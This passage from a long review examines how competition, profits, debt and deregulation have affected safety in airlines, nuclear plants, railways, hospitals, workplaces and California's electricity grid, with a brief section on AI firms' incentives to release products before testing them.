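The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers had made before the experiment, that people would behave more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players often copied their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development next were about 80 per cent higher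 if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

The copying looks like the downward spiral that race models predict. However, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether some would have taken the extra points without one. The finding about copying also emerged only after the planned tests had failed, and it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

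### How a rival can make a firm more careful

Competition gives a firm a strong reason to be careful if customers can find out that it is careless and leave. A monopolist lacks this reason because its customers have to stay. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life, and a manager who wants a quiet life may neglect maintenance as well as the accounts. The extra money that a protected organization has will go to safety only if someone makes the organization spend it that way, which is why La Porte emphasized outside watchers.

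A firm that loses its reputation can lose profits for years. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 that a firm keeps its promises about quality when its future profits from being trusted are worth more than what it could save by cheating once. If skipping inspections saves $10 million, a firm that expects $20 million of such profits will inspect, and a firm that expects $5 million may not. Competition lets customers go elsewhere, but very fierce competition removes the profits that make a reputation worth protecting, as it did for the banks Keeley studied.

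A firm may also hold back so that a rival takes the first risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it first. If the first to release wins many more customers, both may release too early. But each can also learn from the other's release whether the technology is dangerous, particularly when their products are alike and private testing is poor. One or both may then wait too long, even if the only goal were to maximize their combined profit.

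The law can add to the cost of an accident by making the company pay for the harm. Choi and colleagues show that a monopoly's incentives match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of the company's profit, it should pay for a third of the harm. A company that pays less will release its product too readily, even without rivals. Competition can push companies to release even earlier, so liability that is right for a monopoly may be too weak for companies that compete.

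### English hospitals, with and without a fixed price

England's National Health Service has tried competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. In 1991 the government let hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors. Hospitals negotiated prices with these buyers, who could see what a treatment cost and how long patients waited but had little information on how many patients died.

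In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared hospitals that had rivals nearby with hospitals that had few. While a policy promoting competition was in force, the hospitals with nearby rivals had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. They seem to have improved what buyers could see and let other aspects of care get worse.

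The second attempt came in 2006, when patients who needed planned treatment gained the right to choose among hospitals. By then the government was paying a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals had to compete on quality instead of price. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Patients there also went home sooner, and the hospitals did not spend more.

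Critics, including Allyson Pollock and colleagues in the *Lancet* in 2011, objected to studies that credited patient choice with saving lives after heart attacks, because people having heart attacks go wherever the ambulance takes them. Defenders answer that heart attack deaths reflect how well a whole hospital works, and are a fair measure because these patients can't choose their hospital. That is plausible, but it means competition for hip operations must have improved emergency care indirectly, through better management.

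Most hospitals with many others nearby are in cities. If better heart treatment reached city hospitals first after 2006, the improvement would look like an effect of competition, and a comparison-group study can't rule this out completely. But city hospitals did worse than the rest under the earlier rules and better under the later ones, so location alone can't explain both results. The most obvious difference between the two sets of rules is the fixed price, but patients also had more choice under the later rules and could find out more about quality.

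A fixed price encourages better care only if it is higher than the cost of treatment. If a treatment costs £2,500 and the government pays £3,000, the hospital earns £500 from each extra patient, so it has a reason to attract patients by improving its care. If the government pays only £2,000, the hospital loses £500 on each patient it attracts and has a reason to keep its care mediocre.

### When does competition help?

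Competition is most likely to improve safety when buyers can see how safe each firm is, when a fixed price stops firms from competing on price, when a firm pays for much of the harm it causes, and when a firm can come second without being ruined. Buyers often can't see how safe a hazardous operation is, even when its managers are honest. A large hospital treats hundreds of heart attacks a year, so its death rate is some evidence of the quality of its care. But a nuclear plant may run for forty years without a serious accident and still have been dangerous all along. Its customers could not tell from its record, and they would have little reason to pay extra for caution they couldn't see.

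The conditions also vary independently. An electricity company that competes on price has a reason to neglect maintenance its customers never see, but it gains little by delivering power sooner than its rivals. A company developing a new technology may charge high prices and have money to spare, but still cut testing short because the first product to reach the market will keep most of the customers.

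## Do hazardous operators have more accidents when money is short?

Firms can be rich or poor whether or not they face competition, so money may have its own effect on safety. American nuclear plants in the 1980s are a good place to look for this effect because most belonged to regulated monopolies, some of which earned much more than others.

### Nuclear plants and their owners' profits

Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge* (1999), review research on nuclear plants, much of it their own. The research measured a plant's resources by its owner's return on assets, which is profit as a share of the value of everything the company owns. It measured danger by "significant events", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) term for near misses such as complicated shutdowns, failing safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. At 74 plants between 1980 and 1985, low returns in one period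 tended to precede more significant events in the next. Marcus and Nichols advise caution because the analysis used many variables for so few plants, and some of the variables may have been correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Nichols, Marcus and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (1992), a draft report for the NRC. They used each plant's past record, finances, spending and business strategy to model six performance measures, then tested the models on a later period. All the models remained statistically significant except the one for significant events.

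The same report compared violations of NRC requirements from 1983 to 1987 with the owner's profit growth over the previous five years, and found a curved relation. If violations fell by four as growth rose from 0 to 5 per cent, for example, they might fall by less, stay the same or even increase as growth rose from 5 to 10 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that each extra dollar of profit improves safety by the same amount.

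The curve also depended on how much of the company's generating capacity was nuclear. Nichols and colleagues suggest that some combinations of profit growth and dependence on nuclear power lead executives to take more risks. They warn, though, that a plant without violations is not necessarily safe.

### Two plants under budget cuts

To learn what a shortage of money does inside a plant, Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 managers at two plants in 1992 and 1994. The plants used the same reactor technology and started up at about the same time. Industry experts considered one, which the article calls Medallion Juncture, among the best in the country. The other, Peninsula Haven, was among the most troubled.

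Medallion Juncture had used its slack to find problems early. It examined every major component every five years, had more than 40 people working on training, and inspected its reactors even when a supplier said it didn't need to. Then its owner told it to compete on cost with independent power producers, and managers had to cut the budget by as much as 4 per cent. The engineers had more work and doubted that they could stay as watchful as before. In one incident, some people present noticed a problem, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The NRC sent a special investigation team.

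At Peninsula Haven, a new chief executive with a Wall Street background also demanded lower costs. The plant cut the number of senior reactor operators and their retraining time, and gave preventive maintenance a low priority. During a shutdown, equipment in one of its reactors was severely damaged. The damage involved an operator error that earlier studies had warned about. The plant had promised to deal with the problem but hadn't.

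These accounts explain how people can miss a warning when they have too little time or staff to act on it. Neither plant had a catastrophe. The accounts also don't prove that the cuts caused the trouble, because equipment at Medallion Juncture was wearing out and experienced staff were ageing at the same time.

Marcus and Nichols also list four disasters that followed both warnings and cuts: the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, the 1986 loss of Challenger, and the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

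| | Earlier warning | Finances | What was cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The same sequence of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland | Rising costs, and price increases too small to cover them | Staff and construction |
| Bhopal | A journalist's warning and an earlier leak | Three years of losses, and cheaper rival products | Staff, maintenance and training |
| Challenger | An engineer's warning about the seals | Large cuts in NASA's safety spending | Quality-control staff at one centre, from 615 to 88 |
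| Exxon Valdez | The captain's revoked driving licence | Budget pressure | Nine senior safety jobs, and radar coverage |

The list is weak evidence that cuts cause disasters, since it leaves out the organizations that made similar cuts and had no disaster. But it includes two operators without commercial rivals, NASA and the utility that owned Three Mile Island. The utility was short of money because its regulator had not let it raise prices enough, so a monopoly can lack slack too.

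### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have enough accidents for researchers to count them directly. The economist Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, a period that includes the first years after the government opened the industry to competition. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She allowed for the number and length of each airline's flights, its experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines over time.

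An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or about one fewer accident every 13 years for an airline with 300,000 flights a year. Rose's estimate is imprecise and, in this basic comparison, only just distinguishable from zero.

The result came from the smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents, but for the largest airlines it made no clear difference. This contrast in the accident figures could be due to chance, but Rose found a similar pattern in less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. The smaller airlines reported 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, while the largest reported more incidents when they were more profitable.

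Rose suggests that federal inspectors may constrain the largest airlines more tightly, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money. If inspectors are the reason, a firm can have a bad financial year without becoming more dangerous, as long as someone outside the firm insists that it keep spending on safety.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers a much wider range of businesses, matching injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 per cent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. This is a reason to worry about private equity buyouts, which leave companies with a lot of debt.

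Cohn and Wardlaw also ran three comparison-group studies of events that changed how much cash some companies had. In 2004 the government briefly cut the tax on repatriated foreign profits from 35 per cent to 5.25 per cent. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis made it hard for companies to replace loans that happened to fall due then. Throughout the study period, swings in the oil price changed the income of oil companies that also owned other businesses, and the study counted injuries in those other businesses.

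In all three studies, more cash meant fewer injuries. A change in cash flow equal to about 15 per cent of a company's assets changed injuries by an estimated 8.7 per cent in the tax study, 11.9 per cent in the crisis study and 8.4 per cent in the oil study. The tax study is the most convincing, because injuries in its two groups had followed almost identical trends beforehand. In the crisis study the trends differed markedly, and the oil study had only 150 affected workplaces belonging to 19 companies.

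Most injuries at work are things like sprains, bruises and cuts, so these figures are only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

### Does poverty cause accidents, or do accidents cause poverty?

Accidents cost money. An airline that loses an aircraft may also lose passengers and pay more for insurance. Researchers who compared profits and accidents in the same year would therefore find a link even if money had no effect on safety.

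Rose reduced this problem by using the previous year's profits. Cohn and Wardlaw checked whether debt or injuries rose first. Injuries rose after a company's debt rose, but a rise in injuries did not predict more debt later, as it would if injuries were forcing companies to borrow. At nuclear plants, the effect may run in both directions. Plants with more significant events also had more violations, and plants with more major violations produced less power, which leaves the owner with less money for repairs.

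Good management could also explain the link, since capable managers may make more money and have fewer accidents. Rose therefore compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, which removes the effect of any constant difference between airlines, such as consistently better management. The estimated effect of profit became larger and more precise.

When Cohn and Wardlaw made the same kind of comparison within each workplace, the link between debt and injuries remained, but companies with more cash no longer had fewer injuries. Lasting differences between companies therefore probably explain part of the simple correlation.

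Neither comparison accounts for a change of managers, and a bad new chief executive could reduce profits one year and cause accidents the next. The tax and oil studies help because a careless manager cannot change the tax law or the price of oil. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that a shortage of money causes some additional harm. The average effects are modest, mostly between 5 and 12 per cent for fairly large changes in a company's finances.

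### Money that buys little safety

A rich organization isn't necessarily safe. Marcus and Nichols object that Rose measured only how much money airlines had. She had no direct evidence that the profitable ones spent more on maintenance or training.

The Peninsula Haven plant spent money without solving its problems. Senior managers hired one set of consultants after another, which their staff compared to a book-of-the-month club. The plant bought training courses, painted, cleaned up leaks and wrote procedures for writing procedures, but put off more fundamental repairs. Across the industry, plants that the NRC suspected of having the worst safety problems raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77 per cent in the late 1980s, compared with 36 per cent at other plants. High spending can be a sign that a plant is already in trouble.

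Spare money may also let managers lead the quiet life that Hicks described. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that debt makes managers more efficient because it leaves them less spare cash to waste. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that American firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, which fits his argument. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each firm with itself over time, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

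Medallion Juncture is poor evidence that abundance causes complacency. Marcus and Nichols suspect that success made it too confident in its old routines. New instruments let operators pay less attention, and overconfidence contributed to the incident in which those in charge missed the problem, but money was already tight by then and experienced staff were being replaced. The evidence that extra money sometimes makes no difference is stronger, because Rose found no clear benefit among the largest airlines.

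### Pressure on firms that are not poor

A rise in income can make work more dangerous if it comes with a reason to produce more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased substantially when world prices rose. A mine that stops for repairs loses more money when its metal is worth more. When mines received extra cash without this incentive to produce, injuries fell. A boom therefore brings both slack, which reduces injuries, and production pressure, which increases them.

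Shareholders can create the same kind of pressure. In early 2005, eBay's share price fell 22 per cent after its quarterly profit was one cent a share below analysts' forecasts (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) examines whether managers trying to avoid such a fall put workers at risk. It uses 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, covering 2002 to 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

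Companies that met or just beat the forecasts had injury rates about 12 per cent higher than other companies. Their rates were higher than both those of companies that beat the forecasts comfortably and those of companies that missed them. If lack of money were the whole explanation, the companies that missed should have had the most injuries. In the companies that met or just beat the forecasts, injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to spending that managers could easily postpone, such as training.

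This is good evidence, though not proof, that pressure from owners affects injuries separately from a shortage of money. Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure from whether a company met the forecast, so a company that drove its workers hard and still missed would be grouped with the others that missed. A busy quarter could also increase both profits and injuries without any pressure from shareholders.

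Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar pattern in 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, and less likely when they were far above or below it. This conflicts with Rose's figures, which suggest that airlines would be more dangerous in a very bad year. The two studies cover different periods and sets of airlines, and it is not clear which result applies more widely.

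Lenders can also press a company to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after a company broke the terms of a loan and its creditors gained more control. Companies that break loan terms are often short of money too, so this study separates the effect of pressure from the effect of lacking money less clearly than the study of forecasts does.

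But attention from investors need not be harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where governance is weak. Analysts may act as the kind of outside watchers La Porte thought necessary, even though their forecasts give managers a target to meet. Caskey and Ozel also found that the rise in injuries associated with trying to meet forecasts was smaller where unions were strong, where injuries raised the cost of workers' compensation, and where a company relied on government contracts that a poor safety record could put at risk.

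## What happened to safety when protected industries were opened to competition?

Starting in the late 1970s, governments removed protection from several industries in which an accident can kill many people. The United States let airlines and railroads set their own prices, Britain and Japan privatized their national railways, and American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. If safety required insulation from competition, accidents should have become more common afterwards, or at least declined more slowly than before.

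The NRC warned in its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* that competition could leave some owners of nuclear plants unable to pay for safe operation or for dismantling the plants afterwards. So it hired researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and two consulting firms to study industries that had already been opened to competition, and told them to look mainly for harm. Their report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), covers US aviation, US railroads and British nuclear power. The team reviewed published research and interviewed managers, union representatives and safety regulators, but did no statistical analysis of its own.

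Even so, the researchers found that both American industries generally had better safety records after deregulation than before. In Britain, competition made nuclear plant managers pay closer attention to equipment reliability and to the regulator's requirements. The researchers concluded that competition need not harm safety, particularly where safety measures also help a company produce more.

The researchers warned mostly about the transition to competition. "The rate of change with deregulation can create safety problems," one of them, Vicki Bier, said in a report by the environmental news service edie. American railroads increased their yearly investment in track fivefold but halved their workforce, and federal investigators later listed short staffing and fatigue among the causes of major accidents. British reactor operators also cut staff and relied more on contractors. The safety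 regulator worried that they were losing knowledge only long-serving employees had, so it added a new condition to their licences.

An airline merger can be dangerous if procedures change too fast, even if neither airline is short of money. When Republic Airlines absorbed Airwest, every Airwest pilot who flew DC-9s had to switch to Republic's procedures on the same day. In 1983 a Republic flight lost power and descended from 35,000 to 13,000 feet before the crew restarted the engines. The aviation writer John Nance suspected that confusion about the fuel pumps had contributed.

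### American airlines after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. According to the NRC report, between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. It based fares on an assumed return of 12 per cent, and it gave struggling airlines preference for the most profitable routes. No airline had gone bankrupt since the board was created in 1938.

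The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 opened prices and routes to competition but left the FAA's safety rules and inspections in place. Fares fell sharply and traffic grew. By one count, 128 new airlines started, but only 37 still existed in November 1987.

Airline accident rates continued to fall after deregulation. In the first six years, the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure was less than a third of its earlier level. In 1986–88 that rate rose by about half and the rate of accidents caused by pilot error doubled, though both stayed below their levels before deregulation. The growth in traffic had created a shortage of experienced pilots. In 1983 only 1 per cent of the pilots hired by major airlines had flown less than 2,000 hours, but by 1986 the figure was 13 per cent.

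Airlines also ran their engines longer between major overhauls, and the engines did not fail more often. Some of the maintenance that protected airlines had paid for may therefore have done little for safety. But not all the savings were harmless. The government fined Eastern Airlines $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged the airline with falsifying maintenance records. Eastern admitted some of the charges. It had been short of money and in conflict with its unions since before deregulation.

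The new airlines were the most worrying part of the record. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated in 1989 that a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 870,000 per flight on new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on long-established ones. They concluded that deregulation had made domestic jet travel about 60 per cent riskier from 1979 to 1986 than it would otherwise have been. However, their figure for new airlines is based on three fatal accidents, one of them at a former charter company with long experience of flying jets. A later government study, which covered more accidents, found that from 1990 to 1994 airlines with no more than five years' experience had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines.

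Competition probably put some passengers at greater risk in the early years by letting in inexperienced companies, but the long-run improvement in safety was much larger. Barnett estimated that a passenger's risk of death on commercial flights worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, American passenger airlines, apart from small commuter services, went almost 16 years without another crash that killed more than one person. That period ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

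### Railroads that protection had made poor

American railroads always had private owners, but before 1980 federal regulators controlled their prices and made it hard for them to abandon routes that lost money. Regulation gave them little protection, because trucks could still take their freight. According to Savage (2003), as cited in Evans's *The economics of railway safety* (2013), the railroads couldn't afford to maintain their track properly in the 1960s, while new freight cars were putting more weight on it. Broken rails caused a sharp rise in derailments.

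After deregulation, the railroads became more profitable and spent more on track and trains. Deaths fell most among people using level crossings, then among railroad staff, and least among trespassers. Clarke and Loeb (2005) also linked deregulation to fewer deaths and suspected that higher profits were the reason.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from deregulation. Between 1970 and 1980 the government also gave the railroads' safety regulator stronger powers and paid for better level crossings. Safer roads and driving explain about 40 per cent of the long-term fall in crossing collisions, according to one estimate that Evans cites. Still, economic regulation clearly reduced the railroads' slack, and opening them to competition gave them more money for safety, the opposite of what happened to banks in Keeley's account.

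### Reactors that had to sell their power

Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom* that a utility under rate-of-return regulation may neglect its operations because its profit depends on the capital it has invested. When American states began restructuring their electricity industries in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell the power in competitive markets. The other half stayed with price-regulated utilities, including Diablo Canyon, which PG&E kept despite California's disastrous restructuring.

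Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, accounting for differences in technology and size. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) estimates that the reactor sales led to fewer unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers at the reactors sold also received less radiation. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the direction of the effects stayed the same when she varied the method.

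Nuclear reactors sold to independent companies became safer even though they ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these reactors increased their output by 10 percentage points of capacity, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total. They did this mainly by shutting down less often and for shorter periods.

Hausman suggests that the owners became more careful because shutdowns now cost them so much. Suppose a reactor generates 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, sells each for $40 and spends $15 per megawatt-hour on fuel and other costs it avoids when shut down. An unplanned one-day shutdown would cost its owner $600,000 in lost profit, before any repairs. A utility whose customers cover its approved costs may lose much less.

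PG&E had a similar incentive at Diablo Canyon after 1988, and consumer groups feared that it would keep the reactors running when it should have shut them down. Across the reactors that utilities sold, the incentive to prevent faults seems to have outweighed the temptation to ignore them. But competition may not be the only reason. Several buyers specialized in running reactors and assembled large fleets of them, so they may have known more than the previous owners.

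The incentive also works only while a reactor has profitable years ahead of it. Hausman warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip some repairs. This warning has become more relevant since the sales, because some reactors have been closing early, which the blog Nuke Power Talk (2017) described as one of the main effects of competition.

### Hatfield and the British accident trend

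Britain went further than most countries in breaking up its railway. From 1994 the government divided British Rail, the national operator, into about 100 organizations and privatized them. Railtrack, which owned the track and signals, became a company with shareholders in 1996 and paid contractors to do the maintenance.

On 17 October 2000 an express train travelling at 185 kilometres an hour derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring about 70. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the immediate cause was a rail that broke into pieces. Repeated heavy loads had covered the rail with cracks.

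Engineers had known about this type of cracking since the 1970s. In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Kemp explains that much of British Rail's engineering knowledge had passed to contractors, so Railtrack's staff could not properly check the contractors' work. One manager, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety." Kemp, an engineer, blames the way the government broke up the industry, because it left no single organization responsible for both the wheels and the rails. He concedes that British Rail had not managed the problem well either, and had never mentioned this type of cracking when it ordered trains.

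Railtrack collapsed in 2001. Its successor, Network Rail, which the government now owns, replaced and ground down rails at a much higher rate but needed a 200 per cent increase in subsidy to do so. Kemp concludes that the privatized track company could never have earned enough to pay for the maintenance its network needed.

The accident figures point to a different conclusion. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) measured how quickly accidents per kilometre travelled fell under British Rail from 1967 to 1993. He then projected that trend forward and compared it with the accident record after privatization. The table gives his figures for roughly 1994 to 2003, as reproduced in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010).

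| | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 39.6 | 59 |
| Other fatal accidents, such as a train hitting a track worker | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly without deaths | 1,146 | 915 |

After Britain privatized its railways, every type of accident was less frequent than the earlier trend predicted. Only deaths in train accidents were higher, because 31 people died in one collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. In Japan, Evans counted 331 train accidents in the 20 years after privatization in 1987. The earlier trend predicted 452, but the difference could be due to chance.

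The journalist Christian Wolmar argued in 2001 that neither Ladbroke Grove nor Hatfield would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but replies that British Rail might have had other accidents that privatization prevented. He is right that two crashes cannot show whether the whole railway became more dangerous. But Hatfield is still useful evidence of how a company can lose the ability to notice a known danger, which a count of accidents would not reveal until a train crashed.

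Later figures are even better. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, reports that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun. A derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland killed three people the following year. These figures are little evidence of how safe the railway would be under a track company with shareholders, because Network Rail, which had no shareholders and received a large subsidy, ran the track throughout that period.

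### Why accidents did not become more common

In each of these industries, the government removed economic protection but kept the safety rules. Airlines could cut fares, but none could legally save money by skipping a required inspection. Some governments also strengthened enforcement. According to the OECD report, Britain's railway inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, about 70 when privatization began and 200 by 2006. But the FAA lost staff and funding around the time of airline deregulation, and later found that it had too few people for the extra work. The problems at new airlines and at Eastern emerged while the agency was short of inspectors.

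Enforcement also helps explain why shutdowns were so expensive for reactor owners. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Owners had another reason to worry about safety at each other's plants, because one serious accident anywhere would be disastrous for the whole nuclear industry, as Bier told the University of Wisconsin-Madison. An inspection body the industry set up after Three Mile Island kept visiting reactors of both kinds.

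Technology was improving at the same time. Fatal train accidents per kilometre fell by 5.5 per cent a year in Britain from 1967 to 2003, by Evans's estimate. According to Imperial College London, they fell by 5.3 per cent a year from 1990 to 2016 across Europe, where most national railways remained in state hands. A new system that automatically stops trains at red signals also made British lines safer after Ladbroke Grove. Privatization therefore probably contributed little to the British improvement. Better technology may also have hidden some harm from airline deregulation, according to the NRC report.

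Public money continued to protect some companies after they were formally opened to competition. Large subsidies kept Britain's nuclear operators financially healthy in the years after privatization, and the NRC team thought that staff cuts might have been more severe without the subsidies. When British Energy, the largest operator, ran short of cash in 2002, the government lent it enough to keep operating.

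### Disasters too rare to count

Even the British railway figures do not rule out a serious decline in safety. There were about two fewer fatal train accidents than expected under British Rail, but the margin of error is about ten either way. The data are therefore compatible with up to eight more accidents than expected, an increase of roughly three-quarters.

The problem is much worse for nuclear power. Suppose a reactor owned by a utility has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and selling it raises that chance tenfold. Fifty reactors could then run for ten years after their sale with about a 61 per cent chance of no meltdown.

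Hausman assumes that the risk of catastrophe rises and falls with the smaller events she counted. This assumption is reasonable for a worn pump that both stops production and weakens the plant's defences. It is less convincing for a flood wall or backup generator that the plant may need once in a century, because neglecting these doesn't reduce this year's output. Competition gives an owner the least reason to pay for protections that matter only in a disaster, and the records contain almost no evidence about those protections.

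Accident records can also miss harm outside the country or industry they cover. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people but don't appear in the figures for American airlines, because the aircraft belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. When deregulation moved some American freight from rail to road, deaths rose slightly because trucks are more dangerous than trains.

Little research exists to fill these gaps. In a review described in the OECD report, Egan and colleagues (2007) searched more than 13,000 titles for evidence on how privatization affects health and safety in any industry and found only 11 usable studies. These contained no robust evidence that injuries increased, although the strongest study found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatization that came with job cuts. Rune Elvik's 2006 review of 25 studies of transport deregulation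 found no general harm to safety.

### Can an exposed industry be highly reliable?

These cases make it hard to argue that high reliability requires insulation from rivals. American airlines compete on price, answer to shareholders and often go bankrupt, yet they have gone many years at a time with almost no deaths. The reactors that utilities sold became safer by every available measure after they lost their guaranteed income. Luck is a poor explanation for the airlines' long record, since they make millions of flights a year, though someone who thinks protection is necessary could still argue that the reactors have just been lucky so far.

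The claim may still hold in a narrower form. Competing companies can run a hazardous technology safely when they already understand it well, when a dangerous fault usually costs them income, and when an independent regulator can stop any of them from operating. These industries all kept their regulators when they lost their economic protection, so their records can't show how safe competing companies would be without a safety regulator.

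## What became of California's electricity system, one of the first cases studied?

In 1998 California opened its electricity industry to competition and split up one of the exemplars. PG&E lost control of the high-voltage grid, the operation described in the Berkeley group's 1987 article, but kept Diablo Canyon and its monopoly over local wires and gas pipes. The grid's operators therefore lost much of their protection from competition, while the utility kept most of its protection. Outsiders later examined both closely.

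### A market that lasted three years

A 1996 state law created a wholesale power market and a new non-profit body, the California Independent System Operator (ISO), to run the transmission lines, which the utilities still owned. The three big utilities sold all their fossil-fuelled plants in California and had to buy the power they lacked on the new market. *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow, 2001) explains that the state froze retail prices because everyone expected wholesale power to be cheap. Wholesale prices rose by 500 per cent between the second half of 1999 and the second half of 2000, and in early 2001 they averaged more than $300 per megawatt-hour. If a utility could recover $60 of that from its customers, it lost $240 on every megawatt-hour. PG&E stopped paying some of its bills in January 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in April. The state bought power in the utilities' place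 and had spent roughly $10 billion by August.

Demand had grown faster than the supply of new plants, and low rainfall had reduced hydroelectric power. Some sellers made the shortage worse. The California Public Utilities Commission later reported that generators had not offered all their power during blackout hours. In *The California Electricity Crisis*, Sweeney (2002) puts most of the blame on the governor and other politicians, who kept retail prices low during a shortage, and he objects to calling the reform "deregulation." If he is right, the crisis is better evidence about one badly designed market than about competition in general, but it still severely tested the people who had to keep the grid running.

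### Inside the control room

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, or the whole system can collapse. PG&E's operators used to balance them with power stations their company owned, but the ISO's operators had to use stations owned by companies that could make more money when power was short.

High-reliability theory suggested that organizations with conflicting interests were unlikely to keep a service reliable together. The organizations it held up as examples had commanded their own equipment and staff, as de Bruijne points out in *Networked reliability*. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) used California to study how organizations with conflicting interests could keep a service reliable when nobody was in command of all of them.

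The operators were under great strain. One morning in January 2001, the shift manager, Tim Van Blaricom, sensed that the state's power supply was plummeting. He told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that what he saw on his screens "made my blood pressure rise". The ISO was meant to buy power mainly in emergencies, but PBS's *Power play in California* reported that it was buying 25 to 35 per cent of the state's electricity from minute to minute.

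Even so, the power mostly stayed on. Schulman and colleagues counted rolling blackouts on six days in 2001, lasting a total of no more than 30 hours. De Bruijne and van Eeten reported eight days and 27 hours in *Systems that Should Have Failed*. Customers went without slightly more than 14,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as the whole state consumed in half an hour.

De Bruijne and van Eeten add that this was within the normal range of the utilities' outages before restructuring. That comparison is a weak test of the ISO's control room, because most ordinary outages begin in local wires, which the ISO did not run. But transmission lines were overloaded more often and the ISO broke more of its operating rules, so the grid was closer to failure than it appears from the blackout figures.

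### Four ways of keeping a grid running

The researchers attributed the result to operators changing their methods as conditions changed. *Making the Most of Mess* (Roe 2013) describes four modes of operating, which depend on volatility and options. Volatility is the extent to which operators face conditions they can't predict or control. Options are the resources and strategies they have for responding.

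| Mode | Volatility | Options | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
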